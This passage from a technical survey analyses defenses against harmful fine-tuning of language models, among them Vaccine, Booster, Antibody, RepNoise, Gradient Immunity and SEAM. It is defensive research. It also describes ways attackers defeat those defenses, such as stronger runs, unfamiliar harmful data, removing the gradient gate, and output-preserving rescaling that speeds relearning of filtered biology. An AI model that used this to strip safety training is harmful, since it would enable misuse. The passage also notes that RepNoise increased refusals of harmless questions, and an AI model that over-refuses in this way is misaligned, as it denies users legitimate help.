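The largest improvement is 9.8 points, at a harmful share of 5%, and most of it disappears at 20%. Even with no harmful data, the ordinarily aligned model gave unsafe answers to nearly half the requests. The Vaccine model apparently scored 43.8% before any user fine-tuning, so there was not much alignment to protect.

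A larger perturbation protected the model more but made it harder to adapt. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2% and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. The direction of the perturbation also mattered. Random noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 53.6% also reduced accuracy to 69.6%, while the computed perturbation at ρ = 2 gave a harmful score of 49.0% with 93.6% accuracy.

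### Perturbing only some layers

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that Vaccine perturbs too many layers. Perturbing only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 23.75% for perturbing all 32.

T-Vaccine uses a small set of harmful answers to choose which layers to train. At regular intervals, it measures the length s_l of the harmful-loss gradient at each layer's embedding and gives that layer a sampling probability of s_l / Σs. At every training step, it draws eight layers by default, perturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. It rarely picks the last ten layers because their gradients are small.

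With 10% harmful data, T-Vaccine had a harmful score of 15.0%, compared with 23.75% for Vaccine and 30.9% for ordinary alignment. Their accuracies were 92.4%, 92.0% and 95.0%, respectively. Because frozen layers need no stored gradients, T-Vaccine reduced peak memory from Vaccine's 34.25 gigabytes to 23.45, few enough to fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. Sampling five layers gave a harmful score of 20.4%, and sampling more than eight gave almost no further improvement.

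Liu and colleagues call the last layers irrelevant to safety and blame the excess perturbation there for Vaccine's weaker result. T-Vaccine's advantage could also come from perturbing the chosen layers more strongly than Vaccine does, since it keeps the total length of the perturbation at ρ but divides it among fewer layers. The later layers may still learn to tolerate disturbances, because a shift in an early layer changes the input of every later one. A test that held each layer's own perturbation constant would separate the two explanations.

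### Booster's regularizer

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) moved the perturbation from the embeddings to the weights. The researchers found that fine-tuning on harmful examples alone sharply lowers the harmful loss and raises the harmful score, whereas fine-tuning on SST-2 alone slightly raises the harmful loss and barely changes the score. They therefore tried to make each training step on harmful data lower the harmful loss by less.

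Let f be the loss on safe answers, h the loss on harmful ones, g = ∇h(w) the harmful gradient, and ĝ = g/‖g‖ its unit vector. Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αĝ)]

The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step. Dividing by ‖g‖ keeps the step length at α regardless of the gradient's size. The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

TAR also simulates harmful training, but it rewards poor performance on the harmful task after the simulated run, whatever the loss was before. Huang and colleagues tried a similar objective with negated cross-entropy, and the model collapsed into repeating a single word. Booster instead penalizes the drop in harmful loss over the simulated step, so raising the loss by the same amount before and after the step doesn't change the penalty.

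A second-order expansion shows what can make the drop small. The loss after the simulated step is approximately

h(w − αĝ) ≈ h(w) − α g·ĝ + (α²/2) ĝᵀHĝ

where H is the Hessian of the harmful loss. Since g·ĝ = ‖g‖, the drop is

h(w) − h(w − αĝ) ≈ α‖g‖ − (α²/2) ĝᵀHĝ

Training can shrink it by making the harmful gradient small or the curvature along that gradient large. The table uses α = 0.1.

| Gradient length ‖g‖ | Curvature ĝᵀHĝ | Drop in harmful loss |
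|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | −0.1 (the loss rises) |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |

Of these two routes, a small gradient would protect better against a real run, because it slows progress at every step length, while high curvature stops only steps long enough to overshoot. If the actual steps have length 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loss of the model with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 20 falls by 0.009 per step, almost as much as it would with no curvature.

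### What the first-order update does

Booster uses the first-order approximation, which ignores how moving w turns the direction ĝ:

w ← w − η[∇f(w) + λ(g − g′)]

where g′ is the harmful gradient after the simulated step. One update takes three forward and backward passes, for ∇f, g and g′.

This approximation is safer here than in MLAC, where it could reverse the sign of the update. After a step of −αĝ, the gradient is g′ ≈ g − αHĝ, so

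g − g′ ≈ αHĝ

The vector Hĝ is also the gradient of ‖g‖, because if the weights shift by δ, g changes by Hδ and its length changes by ĝ·Hδ. So to leading order, Booster's update does ordinary gradient descent on α‖g‖, which reduces the length of the harmful gradient. The terms that the update drops are proportional to α². With a single weight, it drops no terms, because ĝ can only be 1 or −1 and a small shift does not change it.

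The approximation gets worse as Booster succeeds. The ratio of the dropped terms to the kept terms is roughly α times the curvature, divided by ‖g‖. At α = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this ratio is about 0.1 for a curvature of 1 and about 2 for a curvature of 20. The update therefore steers the model well toward small gradients but much less well toward high curvature.

### Which route the measurements support

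Huang and colleagues tracked the harmful loss but did not measure the gradient's length or the curvature, so their evidence for small gradients is indirect.

During ordinary alignment, the harmful loss rose from 1.58 to 3.92 as a side effect of learning to refuse. During Booster's alignment, it reached only 1.74. In later fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, the ordinary model's harmful loss started higher than Booster's but fell much faster, and after 2,000 steps it was lower.

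Penalizing the gradient's length would tend to produce the low starting loss that the researchers call a strange phenomenon. Cross-entropy is steepest where the model is most wrong, so raising the harmful loss tends to enlarge its gradient, which Booster penalizes. Where the harmful loss curves upward like a bowl, the gradient also shrinks as the weights approach the bottom.

A model with a low harmful loss can still refuse, because the loss is an average over all the tokens of a harmful answer, each predicted from the harmful tokens before it. If the first of 100 tokens has a loss of 15 and the other 99 have a loss of 1.6, the average is 1.73, yet the model will almost never begin that answer. Nobody has reported whether Booster's loss is distributed this way.

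Tests of different step sizes also favor the gradient route. At α = 0.01, canceling a gradient of length 1 would take a curvature of 200, so high curvature is unlikely to explain the low harmful score of 4.7%, compared with 8.3% at the default α of 0.1. At α = 0.5, a curvature of 4 would be enough, but the defense failed and the score reached 72.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training and to a simulated step too large to resemble a real one.

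Making the harmful gradient smaller protects the model even though the provider in these experiments fine-tunes with AdamW, which rescales gradients. This is probably because the fine-tuning data mixes harmful and benign examples. AdamW rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and most of that gradient comes from the benign examples. If the harmful part becomes ten times smaller, its share of the step also becomes about ten times smaller. The protection would be much weaker against an adversary who trained only on harmful data, because the rescaling would then offset the smaller gradient.

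### Booster's results in 2024

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples. The GSM8K row uses figures from the appendix because the paper's main comparison seems to use 5% harmful data for that task.

| User task | Harmful score: ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster | Accuracy: ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
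| SST-2 (sentiment) | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 30.7% | 25.2% | 7.1% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.2% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 16.1% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 40.7% | 43.4% | 36.7% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 45.2% |

Booster cut the harmful score by more than half on three tasks and kept or improved accuracy. It did little on AlpacaEval, where the benign examples train the model to comply with open-ended requests, which may weaken refusals. On SST-2, it also lowered the score from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. The protection weakened as the share of harmful examples grew. At 20%, Llama-2-7B's harmful score was 25.5% with Booster and 61.7% without it.

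The method is sensitive to its settings, and bad ones can be worse than no defense. The harmful score was 31.8% with the regularizer switched off, but 77.2% with λ = 100. It was 65.9% when the simulation used only five harmful examples and fell to 5.1% with 50. Differences of a few points mean little, since what appears to be the default configuration scored 8.3% in one comparison and 4.0% in another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ between user tasks, which the provider does not know in advance.

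Alignment took 1.86 hours with Booster, against 0.54 hours for ordinary alignment, and used 8.5 gigabytes more memory. User fine-tuning cost nothing extra.

### Antibody

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reached almost the same regularizer by a different argument. They want the aligned model to sit in a flat region of the harmful loss, and they define sharpness as the most that loss can fall within a distance ρ:

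L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min over ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(φ)

They approximate the minimum with one normalized gradient step of length ρ, which turns L_sharp into Booster's bracket. The difference is in the weight λ, which Antibody recalculates at every step:

λₜ = max{0, (aₜ − ∇L_sharp·∇L_align) / ‖∇L_sharp‖²}

Here L_align is the safe-answer loss and aₜ is the minimum progress on flatness that the defender requires. Suppose ∇L_sharp = (1, 0), ∇L_align = (−0.5, 1) and aₜ = 0.1. Descending the alignment gradient alone would make the harmful loss sharper. The formula gives λₜ = 0.6, and the combined direction (0.1, 1) makes exactly the required progress. If the alignment gradient already makes enough progress, λₜ is zero. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly attribute the protection to small harmful gradients, which Booster's leading-order update also works to shrink.

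Antibody also adds a loss that trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step, and it changes the user's fine-tuning itself. For each example in a batch, it compares the probability of the user's answer y with that of a generic refusal y_r:

r = ln[π(y|x) / π(y_r|x)]

It then converts these scores into weights that sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, two examples that score 0 and −3 get weights of 0.95 and 0.05. An aligned model usually assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get little weight.

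The ablation separates these parts. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with 20% harmful data:

| Training | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Flatness with adaptive λₜ | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flatness and weighted fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Full Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The adaptive version of flatness alone did worse than Booster's constant λ, so Antibody's lead depends on its other two components. The weights also require a provider who runs the fine-tuning, because someone who had downloaded the model could leave them out.

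When 20% of the data was harmful, the average harmful scores on the same four tasks were 33.6% for ordinary alignment, 40.9% for Vaccine, 19.0% for Booster and 7.0% for Antibody. Average accuracy, in the same order, was 62.6%, 60.0%, 65.2% and 63.5%. Booster therefore still helped when another group tested it, but Vaccine did worse than ordinary alignment on three of the four tasks. Even Antibody had a harmful score of 24.2% on AlpacaEval. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Booster's harmful score rose considerably when fine-tuning ran for more epochs.

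### Combining the two perturbations

Vaccine and Booster can be combined in one training step, because Vaccine changes how the model computes the safe-answer gradient and Booster adds a separate term to it. Huang and colleagues tested this combination in the Booster paper, using only 500 alignment examples. Averaged over five sizes of user dataset, the harmful score was 62.1% for Vaccine, 45.1% for Booster and 41.2% for both, and accuracy stayed between 93.4% and 94.1%. Adding Vaccine to Booster therefore lowered the harmful score by about 4 points, but it required a fourth pass per step.

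In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster again, as VaccineBooster, and measured refusals separately from harmful content. They aligned Llama-2-7B for three epochs and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. Before this fine-tuning, every model refused all ten test requests. The moderation score comes from an OpenAI classifier, and lower is safer.

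| Alignment | Moderation score afterward | Refusal rate afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 50% |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |

Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing embeddings mainly makes the content safer, while dampening harmful weight updates mainly preserves refusals. They present this as an observed pattern, not an established effect, and the data give it little support. The refusal rates of 50% and 20% represent five and two refusals out of ten requests, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). In a second run, the same VaccineBooster configuration refused 40% of the requests. The study does not include an ordinarily aligned model for comparison.

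Some results also conflict with the proposed division of labor. The content produced with Vaccine alone was slightly less safe than with Booster alone. In the combined method, raising ρ to 4 lowered the moderation score to 0.221, but raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 also lowered it, from 0.329 to 0.283, and the refusal rate fell from 40% to 30%.

The settings also make it harder to draw conclusions about the two mechanisms. Akram and colleagues scale the perturbation to length ρ in each layer separately, whereas Vaccine applies that limit to all the layers together. With 32 layers and ρ = 2, their total perturbation has a length of about 11.3 rather than 2. They set λ to 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than Booster's default, with the same simulated step length. In the 2024 tests, λ = 0.1 was already too small to provide most of the benefit, and the harmful score was 25.6%, compared with 8.3% at the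 default. Their Booster-only model may therefore have behaved much like an ordinarily aligned one.

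## Representation noising and null-space layers

A layer can learn to treat two examples differently only if the numbers it receives for them differ and a gradient reaches it. Booster's penalty shrinks the harmful gradient without targeting either condition. Representation noising targets the first condition by making the activations (the numbers each layer computes) for harmful text resemble random noise. Null-space layers target the second by stopping the gradient during backpropagation, without changing the activations.

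### Noise and ascent in every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced RepNoise for language models that an adversary has already downloaded. The defender collects harmful questions, each with one harmful and one safe answer, and minimizes

ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

Here ℓ_stability is cross-entropy on the safe answers. ℓ_ascent is cross-entropy on the harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from samples of a standard normal distribution. The last two terms skip the tokens that the safe and harmful versions share, mainly the question, because the model must still process the question correctly to refuse it.

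RepNoise maximizes the logarithm of the harmful loss ℓ, because ℓ itself can grow large enough to dominate the other loss terms. The gradient of ln ℓ is ∇ℓ/ℓ, so the ascent gradient is scaled down more as ℓ grows. The paper's formula applies the weight β to the ascent term, but its pseudocode applies β to the noise term. With the chosen values of α = 1 and β = 0.001, it is unclear which of the two terms gets the tiny weight.

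Ordinary gradient ascent computes the harmful loss only at the model's output, so training can raise that loss by changing the last few layers and leaving the earlier ones mostly unchanged. RepNoise therefore applies the ascent at every layer. It passes each layer's activations through the model's output layer, which normally turns only the final hidden state into token scores, and averages the resulting losses. This penalizes an early layer whose activations already predict the next harmful token, even if later layers would have suppressed it.

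Rosati and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful answers. The scores below are a classifier's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how harmful the model's answers are. The paper labels some of these rows "with", but its discussion shows that they mean "without".

| Defensive training | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 1,000 examples, higher rate | 10,000 examples, higher rate |
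|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Without noise | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Without ascent | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ascent at the output only | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

In representation noising, the noise gives no protection by itself. Layer-wise ascent alone stops the weakest fine-tuning run, and adding noise extends the protection to longer and faster runs. The protection disappeared when the researchers froze the first ten layers during defensive training, but freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

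### The mutual-information argument

The reasoning behind RepNoise uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|Z) is the entropy that remains once Z is known. If X is a fair coin flip, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69, when Z is a copy of X, and zero when Z is constant.

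Now let X be harmful text, Z the activations it produces and Y the model's output. The output depends on the text only through the activations, so it cannot contain more information about the text than they do:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

By the data processing inequality, a model's output can't contain more information about the text than its activations do. Gradient ascent at the output reduces the information in the output, but the activations can still contain much of it, in which case fine-tuning only has to reconnect the output to that information. If the activations follow the same noise distribution whatever the text is, neither they nor the output contain any information about it.

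Rosati and colleagues also state a theorem that the starting weights that minimize I(X; Z) minimize the probability that fine-tuning reaches harmful weights. The proof is weak. It uses a simplified formula in which that probability contains the factor exp[L(θ₀) − L(θ*)], where θ₀ is the released model and θ* the harmful one. Raising the loss at θ₀ makes this factor larger, but the proof works only if it shrinks. The proof also treats large gradients as an obstacle to the adversary, although they normally speed up training. It also drops a curvature-related term that the researchers acknowledge might matter a great deal.

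The implemented noise loss doesn't enforce zero information either. It compares a batch of activations with a batch of noise samples, so it measures only their overall similarity. If X is normally distributed and Z is an exact copy of X, Z matches the noise perfectly but still reveals X completely.

### Why similar activations slow learning

The chain rule gives a better reason to expect some obstruction. The same effect may explain TAR's plateau, where the output layer would learn little from nearly identical hidden states, but it applies to any layer. If a layer computes Wx and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the gradient on W over a batch of N examples is

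(1/N) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ

If every example gives the layer the same input x̄, the gradient with respect to W becomes δ̄x̄ᵀ, where δ̄ is the average of the δᵢ, so the information about which example needed which correction is lost. Any change to W also shifts the output by the same amount for every example, so the layer cannot learn to separate them.

When the inputs differ only slightly, the layer can still learn to tell them apart, but slowly. Suppose two examples have inputs (1, ε) and (1, −ε) and targets +1 and −1, and the layer has a single output and both weights at zero. With the loss ½(output − target)², the values of δ are −1 and +1, and the average gradient is (0, −ε). One step with learning rate η moves the outputs to +ηε² and −ηε². With η = 0.5, each output moves by 0.5 when ε = 1, but by only 0.005 when ε = 0.1.

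The difference enters twice, first in the gradient and again when the updated weight multiplies the input. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and ε², as in the two-weight example at the start, so the condition number is 1/ε². The loss is steep along the shared part of the input and flat along the useful difference. Adam would again remove most of the slowdown.

The argument applies to one layer at a time. The preceding layer receives the gradient Wᵀδ, which can differ between examples even when x does not, so that layer may learn to separate the examples again. The first layer always receives distinct inputs, because different tokens have different embeddings. This fits the result that RepNoise fails when the early layers are frozen. A Transformer also adds each layer's contribution to a running sum that carries earlier information forward, and RepNoise adds noise to the contributions,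 not to the sum.

### How well RepNoise worked

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Vaccine, tested outside its intended setting, resulted in scores between 0.28 and 0.76. On a second task, continuing toxic text, RepNoise kept the score at 0.07 or below.

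The defended model's general ability barely changed. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 46% to 45%, and it learned five harmless text-to-data tasks as well as the original model did. But its rate of full compliance on harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 88% to 71%.

These tests favored the defender, who had trained on the same examples the adversary used. Withholding categories of harm from the defender made little difference, with scores staying at or below 0.14, but those categories came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. When the adversary used 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions, HEx-PHI, the score reached 0.74. Extending the defense with 230 other examples from that set lowered the score to 0.01, so RepNoise appears to protect mainly against data the defender can sample.

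Even on the original data, a stronger run over the same 10,000 examples brought the score to 0.74. An ordinary run of that size took 26 minutes on four GPUs. Scores also varied with the random seed. In the paper's table, three seeds gave scores of 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 under the strongest standard run, although the text describes the third seed as resisting the attack. On a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 and four Qwen models, scores never exceeded 0.12, but the lowest scores often occurred because the model no longer produced coherent text.

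*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the image generator Stable Diffusion. It alternates ordinary training on safe images with steps that raise the denoising error on a restricted concept and push each layer's activations toward noise with the same mean and variance. The second kind of step involves only the layers that connect the text prompt to the image. If the mean and variance are treated as constants, the average squared distance to fresh noise is smallest when every activation equals the mean, so this loss pushes toward the indistinct inputs that the chain rule makes hard to learn from. Across 26 objects, GIFT resisted fine-tuning about as well as IMMA, an earlier method that simulates the adversary, and did less damage to other concepts. When the restricted concept was Van Gogh's style, GIFT blocked imitation for about 600 fine-tuning steps. After that,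 the model produced near-copies of the training images that did not match the prompt.

### Null spaces and the cubic layer

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind Booster) instead inserts a fixed component that is meant to pass harmful text forward and block its gradient. The method first stacks the hidden states of harmful examples as the rows of a matrix H. The null space of H is the set of vectors p for which Hp = 0, meaning those orthogonal to every harmful hidden state in H.

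If the harmful hidden states are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), the null space is the third axis. A matrix W that keeps only the third coordinate turns both into zero, but turns a safe hidden state of (1, 1, 2) into (0, 0, 2). In general, W = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space.

Multiplying by W does not by itself block learning. The functions y = x and y = x³ are both zero at x = 0, but y = x has a slope of 1 there, so the gradient passes through unchanged, while y = x³ has a slope of 3x², which is zero. A component shaped like y = x³ therefore contributes nothing at x = 0 and provides no gradient for gradient descent to use. Even at x = 0.01, its output is only 0.000001 and its slope is only 0.0003.

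The null-space cubic layer does the same with vectors. For a hidden state h, written as a row, it outputs

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

The scalar s = hWhᵀ is the squared length of the part of h that lies in the null space. If G is the gradient arriving from the later layers, the gradient passed back is

2(G·h)hW + sG

For a harmful hidden state, hW and s are both zero, so both terms vanish.

The cubic layer's output also vanishes, which would ruin the model's answer, and safe hidden states come out rescaled. An Inverse Adapter after the layer corrects this. Since yWyᵀ = s³ for y = O(h), the adapter recovers the original hidden state as h = y/(yWyᵀ)^(1/3) whenever s is above zero. On 500 harmless examples, the restored model's top-ranked token always matched the original model's.

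Undoing the cubic layer in the forward pass also undoes it in the backward pass. At x = 0.1, the slope of x³ is 0.03 and the slope of the cube root that follows is 33.3, which multiply to 1. For any s above zero, the cubic layer and its inverse together compute the identity function, so the exact gradient passes through unchanged. At s = 0 the inverse does not exist. In the experiments, a separate gate stops the gradient. The component computes the ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖ and sets the gradient to zero if the ratio is at or below a threshold τ. Huang and colleagues present this gate as a practical approximation to the cubic layer, but the algebra suggests that the gate alone blocks the gradient and that the null space only helps determine which examples are blocked.

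Gradient Immunity therefore differs from methods that reshape the loss surface. It leaves the loss surface for the trainable weights unchanged and protects the model only while the gate remains in place. Huang and colleagues therefore assume a partly protected release and exclude any adversary who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the gate. They suggest merging the gate with neighboring layers to make it harder to remove, and describe their own attempt as preliminary.

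### A narrow test

The tested adversary was also limited to about 100 harmful examples, one GPU, and access to the last five Transformer layers. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, across three sets of harmful questions, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 21.5% to 78% without a defense. With the gate, fine-tuning left the rate unchanged in all six cases, at between 1% and 7%.

The design nearly guarantees this result. The defender chose τ to be the largest ratio in a reference set of harmful examples that covered all the adversary's training data. The gate therefore blocked every example, and fine-tuning had no gradient to follow. The test shows that the gate works as intended on known examples, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

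On BeaverTails, the same threshold blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, so an honest user would lose that share of the training signal. After continued training with large updates on data unlike the reference set, the share of harmful examples that the gate blocked fell from 100% to zero.

Capacity is limited because every token adds a row to H. Once the rows span every dimension of the hidden state, no direction is orthogonal to all of them. The exact null space disappeared after 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore use the directions in which harmful hidden states are smallest. With 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails, this version let all safe examples through while blocking 95% of the harmful ones used to build it. With 500, it let through a little over 60% of the safe examples.

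### Does missing information guarantee resistance?

In October 2026, Rosati, the first author of the RepNoise paper, Carbo and a mostly new group of colleagues argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. Two models can compute identical outputs and activations but have different gradients, as happens when one weight grows and the next shrinks to compensate. Mutual information is the same for both. A guarantee based on mutual information alone must therefore set the same minimum number of fine-tuning steps for both models, and that minimum cannot exceed the number needed by the model that trains faster.

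A model whose representation contains no information about the target can still learn quickly. For example, let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the target Y equal X, and let the model's representation be Z = aX with a = 0. Z is always zero, so it contains no information about Y or X. The RepNoise theorem uses the information about X. The squared loss is ½(a − 1)², so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1 and solves the task.

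If a is replaced with a product of two weights, so that Z = abX, the starting points (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give zero output and zero mutual information. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish them, even though their derivatives differ. Gradient descent solves the task in one step from (0, 1) but never moves from (0, 0), where both derivatives are zero. The first case resembles y = x at the origin, and the second resembles y = x³.

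The researchers looked for the same gap in trained models. They gave Pythia-160M, a small language model, a classifier whose released representation was exactly zero for every input. Relearning a news-classification task took between 1 step and more than 500, depending only on the scale of the frozen weights in front of the classifier. Here the adversary could restore the original speed just by raising the learning rate, because all the inputs shrank together. In the earlier example with ε, raising the rate would help less, because the shared part of the inputs keeps its size.

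In one experiment, researchers took a BERT-tiny model that had learned to sort news by topic and trained its hidden states for two topics to resemble those for the others. A simple decoder then extracted less topic information from the final encoder layer than from a random network (0.115 against 0.140). But the modified model relearned the distinction in about 252 steps, while the random network still hadn't learned it after 1,000. In one seed, a rescaling that left every output unchanged cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

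The largest test used two models from the Deep Ignorance project, each with 6.9 billion weights, one of them pretrained on data without hazardous biology. The researchers fine-tuned both on biology questions for 293 steps, using plain gradient steps on small batches. The rescaling took one pass over some of the weights and needed no extra data or training.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
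|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled for speed | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to be slow | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account. The figures for new questions support a milder claim, because rescaling closed only 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. With three seeds and standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, the remaining 6 points could be noise or a real effect of filtering. The test also didn't use Adam, which responds differently to rescaling.

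The counterexample refutes the theorem that minimal information means minimal risk. The 2024 measurements had already given reason to doubt it, because the version of RepNoise that removed more information resisted fine-tuning less. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell harmful answers from safe ones. With β = 4, RepNoise clearly lowered the classifier's accuracy, but the strongest standard run still raised the harmfulness score to 0.65. With β = 0.001, the score stayed at 0.12, although the classifier's average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant.

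The chain-rule argument remains, and it concerns a layer's inputs and derivatives instead of the information in its output. In the counterexample, the weight a learns quickly because its input X still separates the two cases. RepNoise may slow fine-tuning by making such inputs more alike in many layers at once, and the results with frozen layers are consistent with this. The 2024 analysis covered weights, token probabilities and activations but not gradients, and the 2026 experiments did not include a RepNoise model. Measuring each layer's gradient during fine-tuning, before and after a rescaling that preserves the outputs, would show whether the effect occurs and how easily an adversary could remove it.

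## SEAM and CTRAP: making harmful updates damage the whole model

The defenses described so far are mostly designed to leave the adversary with a gradient that is small, blocked or uninformative. SEAM and CTRAP, two methods from 2025, leave a gradient that is strong but misdirected. The adversary can still follow it to lower the loss on harmful answers, but the same updates are meant to make the model collapse, ruining its other abilities. Zloczower and colleagues call this strategy self-destruction, a name that goes back to Henderson and colleagues, whose method aimed only to block one task.

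### Opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced SEAM, which trains the gradients of harmful and benign tasks to point in opposite directions. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss L_b on ordinary instructions. By the first-order rule from the opening section, one gradient step on harmful answers changes the benign loss by the following amount:

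ΔL_b ≈ −η g_b·g_h = −η‖g_b‖‖g_h‖c

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). With η = 0.01, ‖g_b‖ = 2 and ‖g_h‖ = 5, the benign loss changes by −0.1c. When c is 0.3, the benign loss falls by 0.03, so harmful training slightly helps the model's other work. When c is −0.9, the benign loss rises by 0.09.

Adam complicates this because it rescales each weight's step. Suppose g_h = (3, 1) and g_b = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so a plain gradient step on the harmful loss raises the benign loss. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so the benign loss falls. If the cosine is exactly −1, the two gradients have opposite signs in every entry, and both optimizers raise the benign loss. A strongly negative cosine is therefore more reliable than a mildly negative one.

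### The full objective

SEAM minimizes

L(θ) = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd

L_sd is the cosine c. L_ul is the unlearning term, which raises the harmful loss using the same logarithm and layer-wise ascent as representation noising. L_up is cross-entropy on refusals of the same harmful requests. The researchers collected these refusals from GPT-4o. They set α to 1 and β to 0.01, and trained for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 general instructions.

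No term directly minimizes the benign loss. The general instructions only provide a gradient for the harmful gradient to oppose, so the refusal term has to preserve the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal term preserved them better than training on benign answers did. Without the refusal term, the model's general ability was close to chance even before an adversary attacked it.

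SEAM includes the unlearning term because damage to the model builds up gradually, and an adversary who needs only a few steps will finish before the model collapses. The term raises the initial harmful loss so that the adversary needs more steps. Harmful fine-tuning did less damage to the model when the researchers removed this term, and almost none when they removed the cosine term.

### Avoiding the Hessian

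To lower a cosine between two gradients, the defender has to know how each gradient changes as the weights move. The exact derivative is

∇c = H_h(ĝ_b − cĝ_h)/‖g_h‖ + H_b(ĝ_h − cĝ_b)/‖g_b‖

where H_h and H_b are the Hessians of the two losses and the hats mark unit vectors. Each Hessian appears only in a product with a vector v, and a finite difference can estimate that product:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)]/ε

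For instance, if the gradient for a single weight x is 3x, it is 3 at x = 1 and 3.003 at x = 1.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives the curvature, 3. SEAM needs four gradients for its estimate, two at the current weights and two at slightly shifted ones. The estimate keeps the curvature terms that the first-order approximation in SOPHON and TAR drops, but it roughly triples SEAM's training time.

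The bound on the estimate's error shrinks with ε but grows as either gradient gets shorter, so the guarantee is weakest where the benign gradient is nearly zero. If ε is tiny, rounding errors spoil the estimate. The researchers set ε to 0.001. At 0.000001, and at 0.01 or more, the defended model either lost ability before release or collapsed less under attack.

### What sustains the damage

The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, and a well-trained model has a small benign gradient. If ‖g_b‖ is 0.02 instead of 2, the harmful step at a cosine of −0.9 raises the benign loss by only 0.0009.

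The defender can also reach the ideal cosine of −1 with almost no change to the model. Suppose a model has one weight x, with benign loss ½x² and harmful loss ½(x − 10)². At x = 0.001, the benign gradient is 0.001 and the harmful gradient is −9.999, so the cosine is −1. At x = −0.001, it is +1. These two models are practically identical and will respond to fine-tuning in the same way, so the cosine at release cannot explain a collapse by itself.

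Curvature can make the damage grow. After T steps in a nearly constant direction, the benign loss has changed by about

−Tη g_b·g_h + ½T²η² g_hᵀH_b g_h

With ‖g_b‖ = 0.02 and a curvature of 2 along the harmful direction, the first step increases the benign loss by 0.0009 from the gradient and 0.0025 from the curvature. Ten steps increase it by 0.009 and 0.25 in total. As the weights move to higher benign loss, the benign gradient grows and points more directly against the harmful gradient, without any further action by the defender.

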